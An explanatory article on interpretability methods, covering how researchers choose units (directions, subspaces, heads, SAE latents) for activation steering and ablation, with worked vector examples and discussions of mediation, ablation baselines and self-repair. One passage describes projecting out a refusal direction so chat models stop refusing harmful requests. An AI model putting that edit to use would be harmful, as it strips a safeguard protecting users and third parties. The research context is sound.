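# Choosing the unit of intervention in activation steering and ablation

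## What an intervention changes inside a language model

Activation steering and ablation change what a language model computes while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Researchers steer the model by pushing these vectors toward a concept or a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They ablate by removing something from the vectors and observing which behaviour disappears. They use these methods to learn what the model represents or to control what it does.

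In both steering and ablation, the researcher changes one part of the model's internal state and leaves the rest alone. That part is the unit of intervention. It can be as small as one direction in the space of activations or as large as a whole layer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that interpretability studies often don't define their unit explicitly. It also describes a trade-off in which coarse units are few and easy to search through but opaque, while finer units are easier to interpret but far more numerous.

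### From tokens to logits

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then contains two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). A block takes the current vector x as input, computes some function F of it, and adds the result back:

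x_new = x + F(x)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and later blocks receive the output of earlier ones only through it. At each token, it is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a block adds to the stream stays there unless a later block cancels it.

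The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, passes their vectors through a linear map, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. Each head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap. The MLP block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The entries of the wide vector are the neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes some variations in modern models, such as an extra gating matrix in the MLP block,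 but the blocks still read from the stream and add to it.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write them as one contribution from each head, one from each MLP block and one from the original token vector. However, models normalise the vector to a standard size before each block and before the unembedding, so the contributions are separate only if one treats that scale as fixed. The contributions also leave out the indirect effect a head has by changing the input of later blocks.

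Researchers often measure a model's behaviour by comparing two logits. After the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the sensible next word is "Mary", and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as likely as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when measures disagree. It ignores anything that makes both names more likely, and it is close to linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer became less likely. This can happen when an edit damages a model that was leaning toward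 "John", so they advise checking the individual logits as well.

Most of this work assumes a single residual stream, but some recent models have several. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with "manifold-constrained hyper-connections", in which parallel streams run through the network and learned matrices mix them. One member, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 dimensions each. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that a typical block in this model effectively uses about two of the four streams, and that the dominant stream changes with depth. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a much smaller model of this type, set two streams to zero at a time, and then restored one of them. On average, this undid between 58 and 84 per cent of the change in the model's predictions,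 depending on the pair. The streams therefore overlap but are not interchangeable. The formulas for editing a vector work on one stream or on all four joined end to end, but these are different units of intervention.

### The four kinds of unit

A **direction** is a vector d of length 1 in activation space. Any activation h has a single coordinate along it, the dot product h·d. Editing a direction makes sense if this coordinate represents a concept in the model, with larger values where the concept is more present. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one axis of the MLP block's wide vector. The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction that represents a concept can therefore point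 anywhere, so researchers have to estimate it from data, commonly by comparing activations on two sets of prompts.

A **subspace** is the space spanned by several directions, and its rank is the number of independent ones. Some concepts seem to need more than one coordinate. Mueller and colleagues mention the days of the week, which some language models represent on a circle.

A **component** is a part of the model's architecture, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. Researchers ablate or patch a component by replacing its output vector. The architecture determines the candidates, so finding them requires no additional training. But one head can perform several unrelated functions, and replacing its output disturbs all of them.

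A **latent** comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on a model's activations. Researchers built SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions and tolerate some interference between them. This way of storing concepts is called superposition. In one of the paper's small networks, five concepts shared two dimensions by spreading out as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions were 72 degrees apart, so when one concept was fully active, the coordinate along its neighbour's direction was about 0.31. If large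 models use superposition, looking at individual axes will not reveal the concepts.

An SAE tries to recover them. Its encoder computes an activation value fᵢ for every latent i, with negative values set to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activation as a weighted sum of the latents' decoder directions wᵢ, plus a constant b:

h ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the latents' activation values, and the second penalty pushes most of those values to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the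 variance of the activations, so up to 35 per cent may lie outside the dictionary, where editing latents cannot change it.

### The edits, worked on one vector

A residual stream with only three dimensions might have the value h = (2, 1, 3) at some layer and position. If the direction of interest is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coordinate of h along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.

**Adding a vector.** The usual way to steer is to add a multiple of the direction, where α sets the strength:

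h′ = h + αd

With α = 1 the result is (2.6, 1.8, 3), and the coordinate along d rises from 2 to 3. To steer with several directions, one adds a multiple of each. The third entry of h stays at 3 whatever the strength, but the next block receives a rescaled copy of h′. With α = 10 the state becomes (8, 9, 3), and after rescaling to length 1 the third entry is 0.24, compared with 0.80 without the edit. Strong steering therefore weakens the rest of the state, even though the formula doesn't change it directly.

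**Projecting out a direction.** To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here that gives (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose coordinate along d is zero. Unlike addition, this edit changes each state in proportion to its component along d. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses both edits, adding a direction to make chat models refuse harmless requests and projecting it out to stop them refusing harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two formulas. Ablation can also move the coordinate to its average value instead of zero, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language.

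Each formula describes one edit at one layer and one position, so the experimenter has to specify how many such edits to make. After a projection at one layer, a later block can write along d again. The 2024 refusal experiment avoided this by projecting the direction out at all layers and all token positions.

**Projecting out a subspace.** Let P be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Then PPᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace, and removing it gives

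h′ = h − PPᵀh

If the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the result is (0, 0, 3). The direction d lies in this plane, so the edit removes everything that projecting out d removes, plus h's coordinate of −1 along the plane's other direction, (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The columns of P must be perpendicular, because subtracting the projection of h on each of two overlapping directions removes the part they share twice. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula with a pseudoinverse, which corrects for the overlap.

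**Patching** takes the new value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the base) and overwrites a chosen part with the saved values. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that part carries some information about the landmark. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays the same.

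Suppose that the source state is s = (1, 3, 5). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch along one direction as

h′ = h + (s·d − h·d)d

The source has coordinate 3 along d, so the result is (2.6, 1.8, 3). Addition with α = 1 produced the same vector, but only because the source's coordinate happens to be exactly 1 higher than h's. For a base state of (0, 0, 3), addition would raise the coordinate to 1, while patching would raise it to 3.

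Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give the general form, which covers a subspace of any rank:

h′ = h + PPᵀ(s − h)

If d is the only column of P, this is the patch along a direction. If the columns are the first two axes, it gives (1, 3, 3). If they are all three axes, PPᵀ is the identity and h′ is the source state (1, 3, 5), which is whole-state patching. The difference s − h has length 3 and splits into perpendicular pieces of length 1 along d, 2 perpendicular to d in the plane of the first two axes, and 2 along the third axis. The direction, subspace and whole state are nested in the sense that a patch along d transfers only the first piece, a patch in the plane transfers the first two, and a whole-state patch transfers all three.

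A component does not fit into this nest, because it divides the state by origin and not by direction. Say that h is the sum of a token vector (1, 0, 1), the output of one head (0.5, 1, 0) and the output of one MLP block (0.5, 0, 2). Their coordinates along d are 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3. Setting the head's output to zero leaves (1.5, 0, 3), which still has a coordinate of 0.9 along d. (If the MLP block comes after the head, its output will change as well; the example holds it fixed.)

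Editing a latent is different from editing its direction. Suppose the contributions of three active SAE latents add up exactly to h. Their decoder directions are d, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their activation values are 1.25, 1.25 and 3. The coordinate of h along d is 2, but the first latent's activation is only 1.25 because the second latent's direction overlaps with d and contributes the other 0.75. Removing the first latent gives (1.25, 0, 3), which still has a coordinate of 0.75 along d.

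The effect of any of these edits on behaviour depends on the rest of the model. As a simple stand-in for the rest, suppose the logit difference z is either the sum of the second and third entries of the state or just the first entry.

| Edit | State after the edit | Change in z, if z = second + third entry | Change in z, if z = first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d with α = 1, or patch along d | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | +0.8 | +0.6 |
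| Project out d | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Remove the latent with direction d | (1.25, 0, 3) | −1 | −0.75 |
| Set the head's output to zero | (1.5, 0, 3) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Project out the plane | (0, 0, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| Patch the plane | (1, 3, 3) | +2 | −1 |
| Patch the whole state | (1, 3, 5) | +4 | −1 |

In the first case, removing the latent, zeroing the head and projecting out the plane all lower z by exactly 1, so a researcher could not tell them apart from that number alone. In the second case, their effects differ by up to a factor of four. In that case, too, patching along d raises z, while patching the whole state lowers it.

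In real models, too, the effect of a direction depends on context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that the same direction can align well with the change that promotes a concept in one context and poorly in another, and that pushing along a poorly aligned direction can even suppress the concept. A researcher who has found a direction or head that seems to carry a concept still has to work out which edits would test whether it does and which would control the model's behaviour.

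## Deciding what the intervention must show

Before choosing a unit, a researcher has to decide what to claim about it. Grammatical number is a good example because English verbs agree with their subjects. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", "goes" has to agree with "boy", even though "keys" is closer. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in hidden words, handles such sentences in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They hid the verb and counted BERT as correct if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go".

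Suppose that a researcher suspects one unit of carrying the subject's number. Five different claims are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Supporting result | Result that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Number is present in the unit | A classifier can tell singular from plural subjects in new sentences, using only the unit's activations | The model chooses the right verb |
| The model uses it | Changing the number in the unit changes the verb, and random changes of the same size do not | A classifier reads the number accurately |
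| The unit is necessary | Ablating the unit breaks agreement | Patching the unit changes the verb |
| The unit is sufficient | Patching this unit alone from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the verb plural | Ablating the unit breaks agreement |
| Changing the unit controls behaviour acceptably | The edit changes verbs in new sentences and leaves the rest of the text intact | The edit works on the sentences used to design it |

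### Evidence for the five claims

It is easiest to show that a property is present in a model's activations. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from them. Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes could recover a noun's number (singular or plural) almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. But a probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether BERT used number, they trained a probe, projected out the direction it relied on, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe could recover the number.

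Doing this at the subject's position damaged agreement only up to the eighth layer. In the last layers, the subject's number is still present at that position, but BERT no longer needs it there to choose the verb. The directions also depended on the type of word. Projecting out the verb directions at the noun did no harm, nor did projecting out the noun directions at the hidden verb. "The number direction" therefore refers to at least two different units in BERT. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates presence from use for SAE latents. It first looks for latents whose activation values don't overlap between singular and plural prompts, then tests which of these affect the choice of verb.

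A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. For example, two heads might both carry the subject's number to the verb, in a model that produces a plural verb if either head signals a plural. Patching one head's output from a plural sentence into a singular one is then sufficient to make the verb plural, but ablating that head in a plural sentence doesn't change the verb, because the other head still signals a plural. If the model produced a plural verb only when both heads signaled a plural, each head would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

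BERT has some redundancy. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the hidden verb's position from attending directly to the subject, accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points. When they stopped every position from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40. Much of the information evidently reaches the verb through other words. Attention heads can also compensate for one another. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which ablating one head changed what others did. So if ablating a unit does no harm, the model can do without that unit, but it may still use it normally.

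A more practical claim is that the intervention controls the model's output. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies subject-verb agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. To reverse agreement in open-ended text, it reflects the model's state across one axis, so that a state on the singular side moves to the plural side. It applies the edit only where the combined probability of "is", "are", "was" and "were" is high enough, which limits disruption elsewhere. The unit is a single direction, but the edit is precise partly because of this rule about when to apply it.

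Successfully steering a model along a direction does not show that the model itself represents the concept along that direction. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a steering vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. If a probe on a layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer. If an edit to the layer changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

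Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual level, because it concerns what would have happened on the same input without the unit. An experimenter can run the same prompt again with the unit ablated, but the result depends on what else is held fixed, including whether later heads are allowed to compensate. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely.

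### Total and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis gives a way to measure how much of an effect passes through a unit. Let x be a sentence with a singular subject, x′ the same sentence with a plural subject, and z the logit of the plural verb minus the logit of the singular verb. The total effect of changing the subject is

total effect = z(x′) − z(x)

A mediator is a node in the causal graph through which some or all of this effect passes. Its share is the indirect effect, but there are two ways to measure it. Mueller and colleagues run the model on x and give the mediator the value it would have had on x′:

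indirect effect = z(x, with the unit from x′) − z(x)

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the other end. They run the model on x′ and give the mediator its value from x:

indirect effect = z(x′) − z(x′, with the unit from x)

Suppose z is −3 for the singular sentence and +3 for the plural one, for a total effect of 6. Patching the unit's plural value into the singular run raises z to +1, an indirect effect of 4. The remaining 2 is the direct effect, which reaches the output by routes that bypass the unit. Now suppose that patching the singular value into the plural run lowers z only to +2. The second formula then gives an indirect effect of 1. The first indirect effect measures how far the unit is sufficient to produce the change, and the second measures how far it is necessary. They can differ when the unit interacts with other parts of the model, as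 in the example of the two heads.

A large indirect effect is also easier to get with a large unit. All the information in a transformer passes through each layer's output, so patching that output at every position has the same effect as changing the input. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect for any concept, so the researcher learns nothing about how the layer represents number.

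### How the units compare

The survey by Mueller and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026) compares mediators on four criteria. A good mediator uses little of the network (sparsity), covers many inputs (generality), affects only the phenomenon under study (selectivity) and matches what the original model computes (faithfulness). Coarse units tend to do well on generality, and fine ones on sparsity and selectivity. Units that researchers have to find by training an additional component may be less faithful.

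The survey also distinguishes three goals: explaining a behaviour in terms people can understand, verifying a hypothesis about how the model works, and locating a behaviour in order to edit it.

| Unit | Search | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation of a layer or block | Few candidates, easy to test them all | Mixes many concepts | Locating and editing; narrowing down a search |
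| Attention head | Fairly few candidates | Several functions in one head; other heads compensate | Following information between tokens |
| Neuron | Many candidates, but a finite number | Often responds to unrelated things | Verifying a hypothesis; locating a behaviour |
| Direction | Infinitely many candidates, so usually requires training | May not match what the model computes | Explaining a behaviour |
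| Subspace of several dimensions | Requires training, contrast pairs and a specific hypothesis | Training may produce a concept that the model lacks | Verifying a hypothesis |

These are general expectations from published work, and they involve some trade-offs. Mueller and colleagues recommend directions as a starting point for explaining behaviour because people can interpret them, but expect them to be less faithful than neurons or heads. An easily understood explanation may therefore need more checking.

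### Five scores

Each of the following scores answers a different question about an intervention:

- **Effect** is the size of the intended change, such as the shift in a logit difference.
- **Completeness** is how much of the model's use of the concept an ablation removes.
- **Specificity** is how far the effect depends on this unit, as opposed to any change of similar size.
- **Side effects** are changes in behaviour other than the intended one.
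- **Reliability** is how consistently the intervention works across inputs, concepts, models and repeated training.

Showing that an intervention is specific requires a control. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps the sentences from its agreement task but swaps the target words for arbitrary ones. An intervention that is specific to agreement should not carry over to those words.

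The next table uses invented numbers to compare a direction and an attention head. Before any intervention, the model chooses the right verb 98 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Score | How measured | Direction | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Average shift in logit difference after patching | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Completeness | Share of the accuracy above guessing that ablation removes | 50% | 75% |
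| Specificity | Effect divided by that of a comparable random unit | 10 | 3 |
| Side effects | Loss of accuracy in choosing verb tense | 1 point | 8 points |
| Reliability | Share of sentences that shift in the intended direction | 93% | 78% |

The head has the larger average effect and comes closer to being necessary. But patching a random head shifts the logit difference by 1.5, compared with 0.3 for a random direction, and patching the chosen head fails on many sentences despite its large average effect. A researcher would look at the head to find out where agreement fails, but would prefer the direction for changing verbs without disturbing tense.

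Real methods show similar reversals. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared six ways of editing the subject's number in BERT. They used independent probes to measure completeness (whether the number had changed as intended) and selectivity (whether the number of a distracting noun such as "keys" had stayed the same). In the final layer, the repeated projection method from the 2022 BERT study had the highest selectivity of the six, at 0.78, but a completeness of only 0.33. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite side instead of removing its coordinate. It scored 0.72 for selectivity and 1.00 for completeness, which suggests that the type of edit can matter as much as the choice of unit.

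However, Canby and colleagues suspect that projection scored low partly because the probes had not been trained on activations like the ones it produces, since no English sentence has a subject with its number deleted. The scores also measure what a probe can detect, which is not necessarily what the model uses, although more complete edits did tend to damage agreement more. Canby and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, not consistency across inputs.

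### Is there a right unit?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has a correct set of units regardless of the question being asked. Causal abstraction tests proposed units by comparing the network with a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm that stores the subject's grammatical number in a variable N and then uses N to choose the verb. An alignment specifies which part of the network corresponds to N.

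Researchers test the alignment by patching the algorithm and the network in the same way. For example, the base might be "The boy that holds the keys" and the source "The girls near the car". Setting N to its value from the source makes the algorithm produce a plural verb. If the aligned unit carries the subject's number, patching it should make the network produce a plural verb too. If it carries the number of the nearest noun, the patch transfers a singular value from "car", and the network's output should not become plural. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

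Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of units open. Neurons, perpendicular directions and attention heads can all qualify, as long as one can edit each separately. They also allow non-linear units, because they consider it too restrictive to assume that concepts are always directions. They treat the claim that a particular division of the network is useful as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

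Joshi and colleagues agree that experiments can rule units out, but stress that several candidates may survive. For example, if the subject is always the noun nearest the verb in a researcher's sentences, no result on those sentences can separate the subject's grammatical number from the nearest noun's. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a related problem, the Rashomon effect, in which removing either of two properties changes behaviour equally, so the experiment cannot show which one was responsible.

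How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the goal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for steering it may be enough to identify the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. Some more pragmatic researchers would judge a method by its success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is informative about other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail elsewhere. This objection applies most strongly to claims about mechanisms. Researchers can check much of a claim about control directly by testing the edit widely under the conditions of use.

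A more radical objection is that the choice of causal variables is unavoidably subjective. Causal analysis can begin only after someone has defined the variables, and it cannot show that the definitions were right. Even grammatical number can be unclear, since "the committee" is singular in form but many British speakers follow it with "are". A researcher could define N by the noun's form, its meaning or the verb that speakers prefer, and might find a different unit for each. More precise interventions would not settle which definition to use. On this view, researchers should define their variables in plain language, have people check examples against the definitions, and publish the labelling procedure with the code.

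The objection is right about the definitions, but the results aren't arbitrary, because a proposed unit can still fail the patching test once a researcher has fixed what N means. The test needs limits on how an alignment may transform the activations, since without them any network can match any algorithm. Those limits are also a modelling choice.

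## Ablating whole heads, MLP blocks and layers

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with another vector, at one token position or all, and lets the later layers run as usual. The result depends on the replacement vector, and later components may compensate for the loss. Both effects can badly distort estimates of the component's importance.

### The indirect object identification circuit

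Most of the evidence on these problems comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Like the earlier prompt about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, each sentence names two people, repeats one of the names and should end with the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

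Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched in a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the paths from that head to a chosen later target, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. This produced a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a behaviour, made up of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. Previous-token heads supply the induction heads with information they need.
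2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which matter mainly after an ablation.

The study did not analyse the MLP blocks in detail. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together left the model unable to do the task. So a component can seem dispensable when removed alone and still belong to a group that the task depends on.

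### Choosing the replacement value

A vector of zeros, the obvious replacement, is not necessarily neutral. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false, and later blocks treat anything above 2.5 as "true". Setting the unit to zero would signal "false" more strongly than any real input does. Setting it to the average, 2.5, would remove the information better.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component contributed on this input. Spoofing is the insertion of false or incoherent information, which makes later blocks process the input as a different one or puts them in a state that did not occur in training. A measure of importance should capture only deletion, so they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant vector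 that gives the lowest loss on the task. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over constants, and the best constant is at least as good as that average.

They compared the methods on every head and MLP block in GPT-2 Small, using the IOI task. The last column below gives optimal ablation's damage as a share of each method's damage, for the median component.

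| Replacement | The output becomes | What the method assumes | Optimal damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Later blocks treat zero as no information | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average over a reference set | The average is neutral, and the reference set varies everything that should go | 33.0% |
| Resampled | The output on a random other input | Information from an unrelated input does little harm of its own | 17.7% |
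| Counterfactual | The output on a matched input with the relevant detail changed | A good match exists, and whatever the two inputs share may stay | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss | The best constant removes what the component says about the input | 100% |

For the median component, optimal ablation avoids nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation without giving the model any more information about the input. The two methods also rank components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the older methods where it is available, was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

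An optimal constant has the same drawback as the mean, which is that it keeps whatever is the same across the whole task. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI sentences would still signal that a name is repeated. For this reason, Wang and colleagues computed their mean ablations over sentences with three different names, averaging separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. A constant fitted to IOI sentences can still carry the repeated-name signal, so a low score may mean only that the component's contribution hardly varies within the task.

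Finding the constant also takes some computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the task mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component, stopping early if the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

"Mean ablation" can refer to different interventions. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), it replaces a head's output with its average on natural text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), it makes the head attend equally to the current token and every earlier one. The head can then no longer attend to some tokens more than others, but it still adds information about the input to the residual stream.

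### Self-repair

A poor replacement makes a component look too important. Self-repair makes it look unimportant, because later components change their output after the ablation in a way that offsets part of the loss, and the behaviour survives.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over much of the copying. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy.

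McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the model prompts that require factual knowledge and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less. As a result, two measures of a layer's importance disagreed in most layers: how much its output adds directly to the answer's logit, and how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

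In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of narrow tasks. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in the later layers of several models led to self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and for some it exceeded the head's original direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

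Part of the effect comes from the normalisation before the unembedding. Removing a head often makes the final vector smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head causes the rest to be scaled up by 2 per cent. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP block has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation changes the vector's size most, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

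They trace another part to a few MLP neurons that partly cancel the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

How much self-repair matters depends on the purpose of the ablation. A researcher deciding which components belong in a circuit only needs to separate the important ones from the unimportant ones, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Moderate self-repair would therefore mainly change the result for borderline components. It is much more likely to undermine a claim about how much a head contributes, or that it contributes nothing. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

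### Placing ablations on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that much of the apparent repair exists before the ablation, as a fixed opposition between two parts of the model, and that the repair looks irregular because standard ablations disturb the model by uncontrolled amounts.

Their scale uses pairs of inputs from opposite classes, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single detail. Let a be a unit's activation on the input being tested and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the unit to a value v then amounts to a dose

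λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite class.

The unit with activation 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one has m = 2.5 and Δ = −3. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 2.5/(−3) ≈ −1.67, which is past the opposite-class value. On the false statement, the contrast changes sign, so the same edit gives λ ≈ +1.67 and strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

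Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set contains both classes equally, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. If the two activations are 2.6 and 2.4 and the overall mean is 2, the dose is −5 because the activations differ so little. When resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements, a donor from the same class gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while a donor from the opposite class gives a dose near −1. The two cases are about equally likely, so averaging over them mixes quite different interventions.

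Ahmad and colleagues tested what happens downstream in Llama 3 (8B), Gemma 2 (9B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Mistral v0.3 (7B), each in the version trained to follow instructions. The models had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of a set of later units contributed to the correct verdict. They had picked the later units from the weights alone, for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity. Their hypothesis is that each contribution follows a straight line:

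E(λ) = c + γλ

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has c = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. In the intact model, at λ = 1, it contributes −0.79, so it works against the correct verdict. Moving the core to its midpoint, λ = 0, raises the contribution by 0.40 to −0.39, and at λ = −1 the neuron contributes almost nothing. An experimenter who saw only the ablated model might describe the neuron as compensating, but it opposes the verdict less because of a slope it already had in the intact model. A unit with a positive slope, called a relay, loses part of its contribution when the core is moved to its midpoint.

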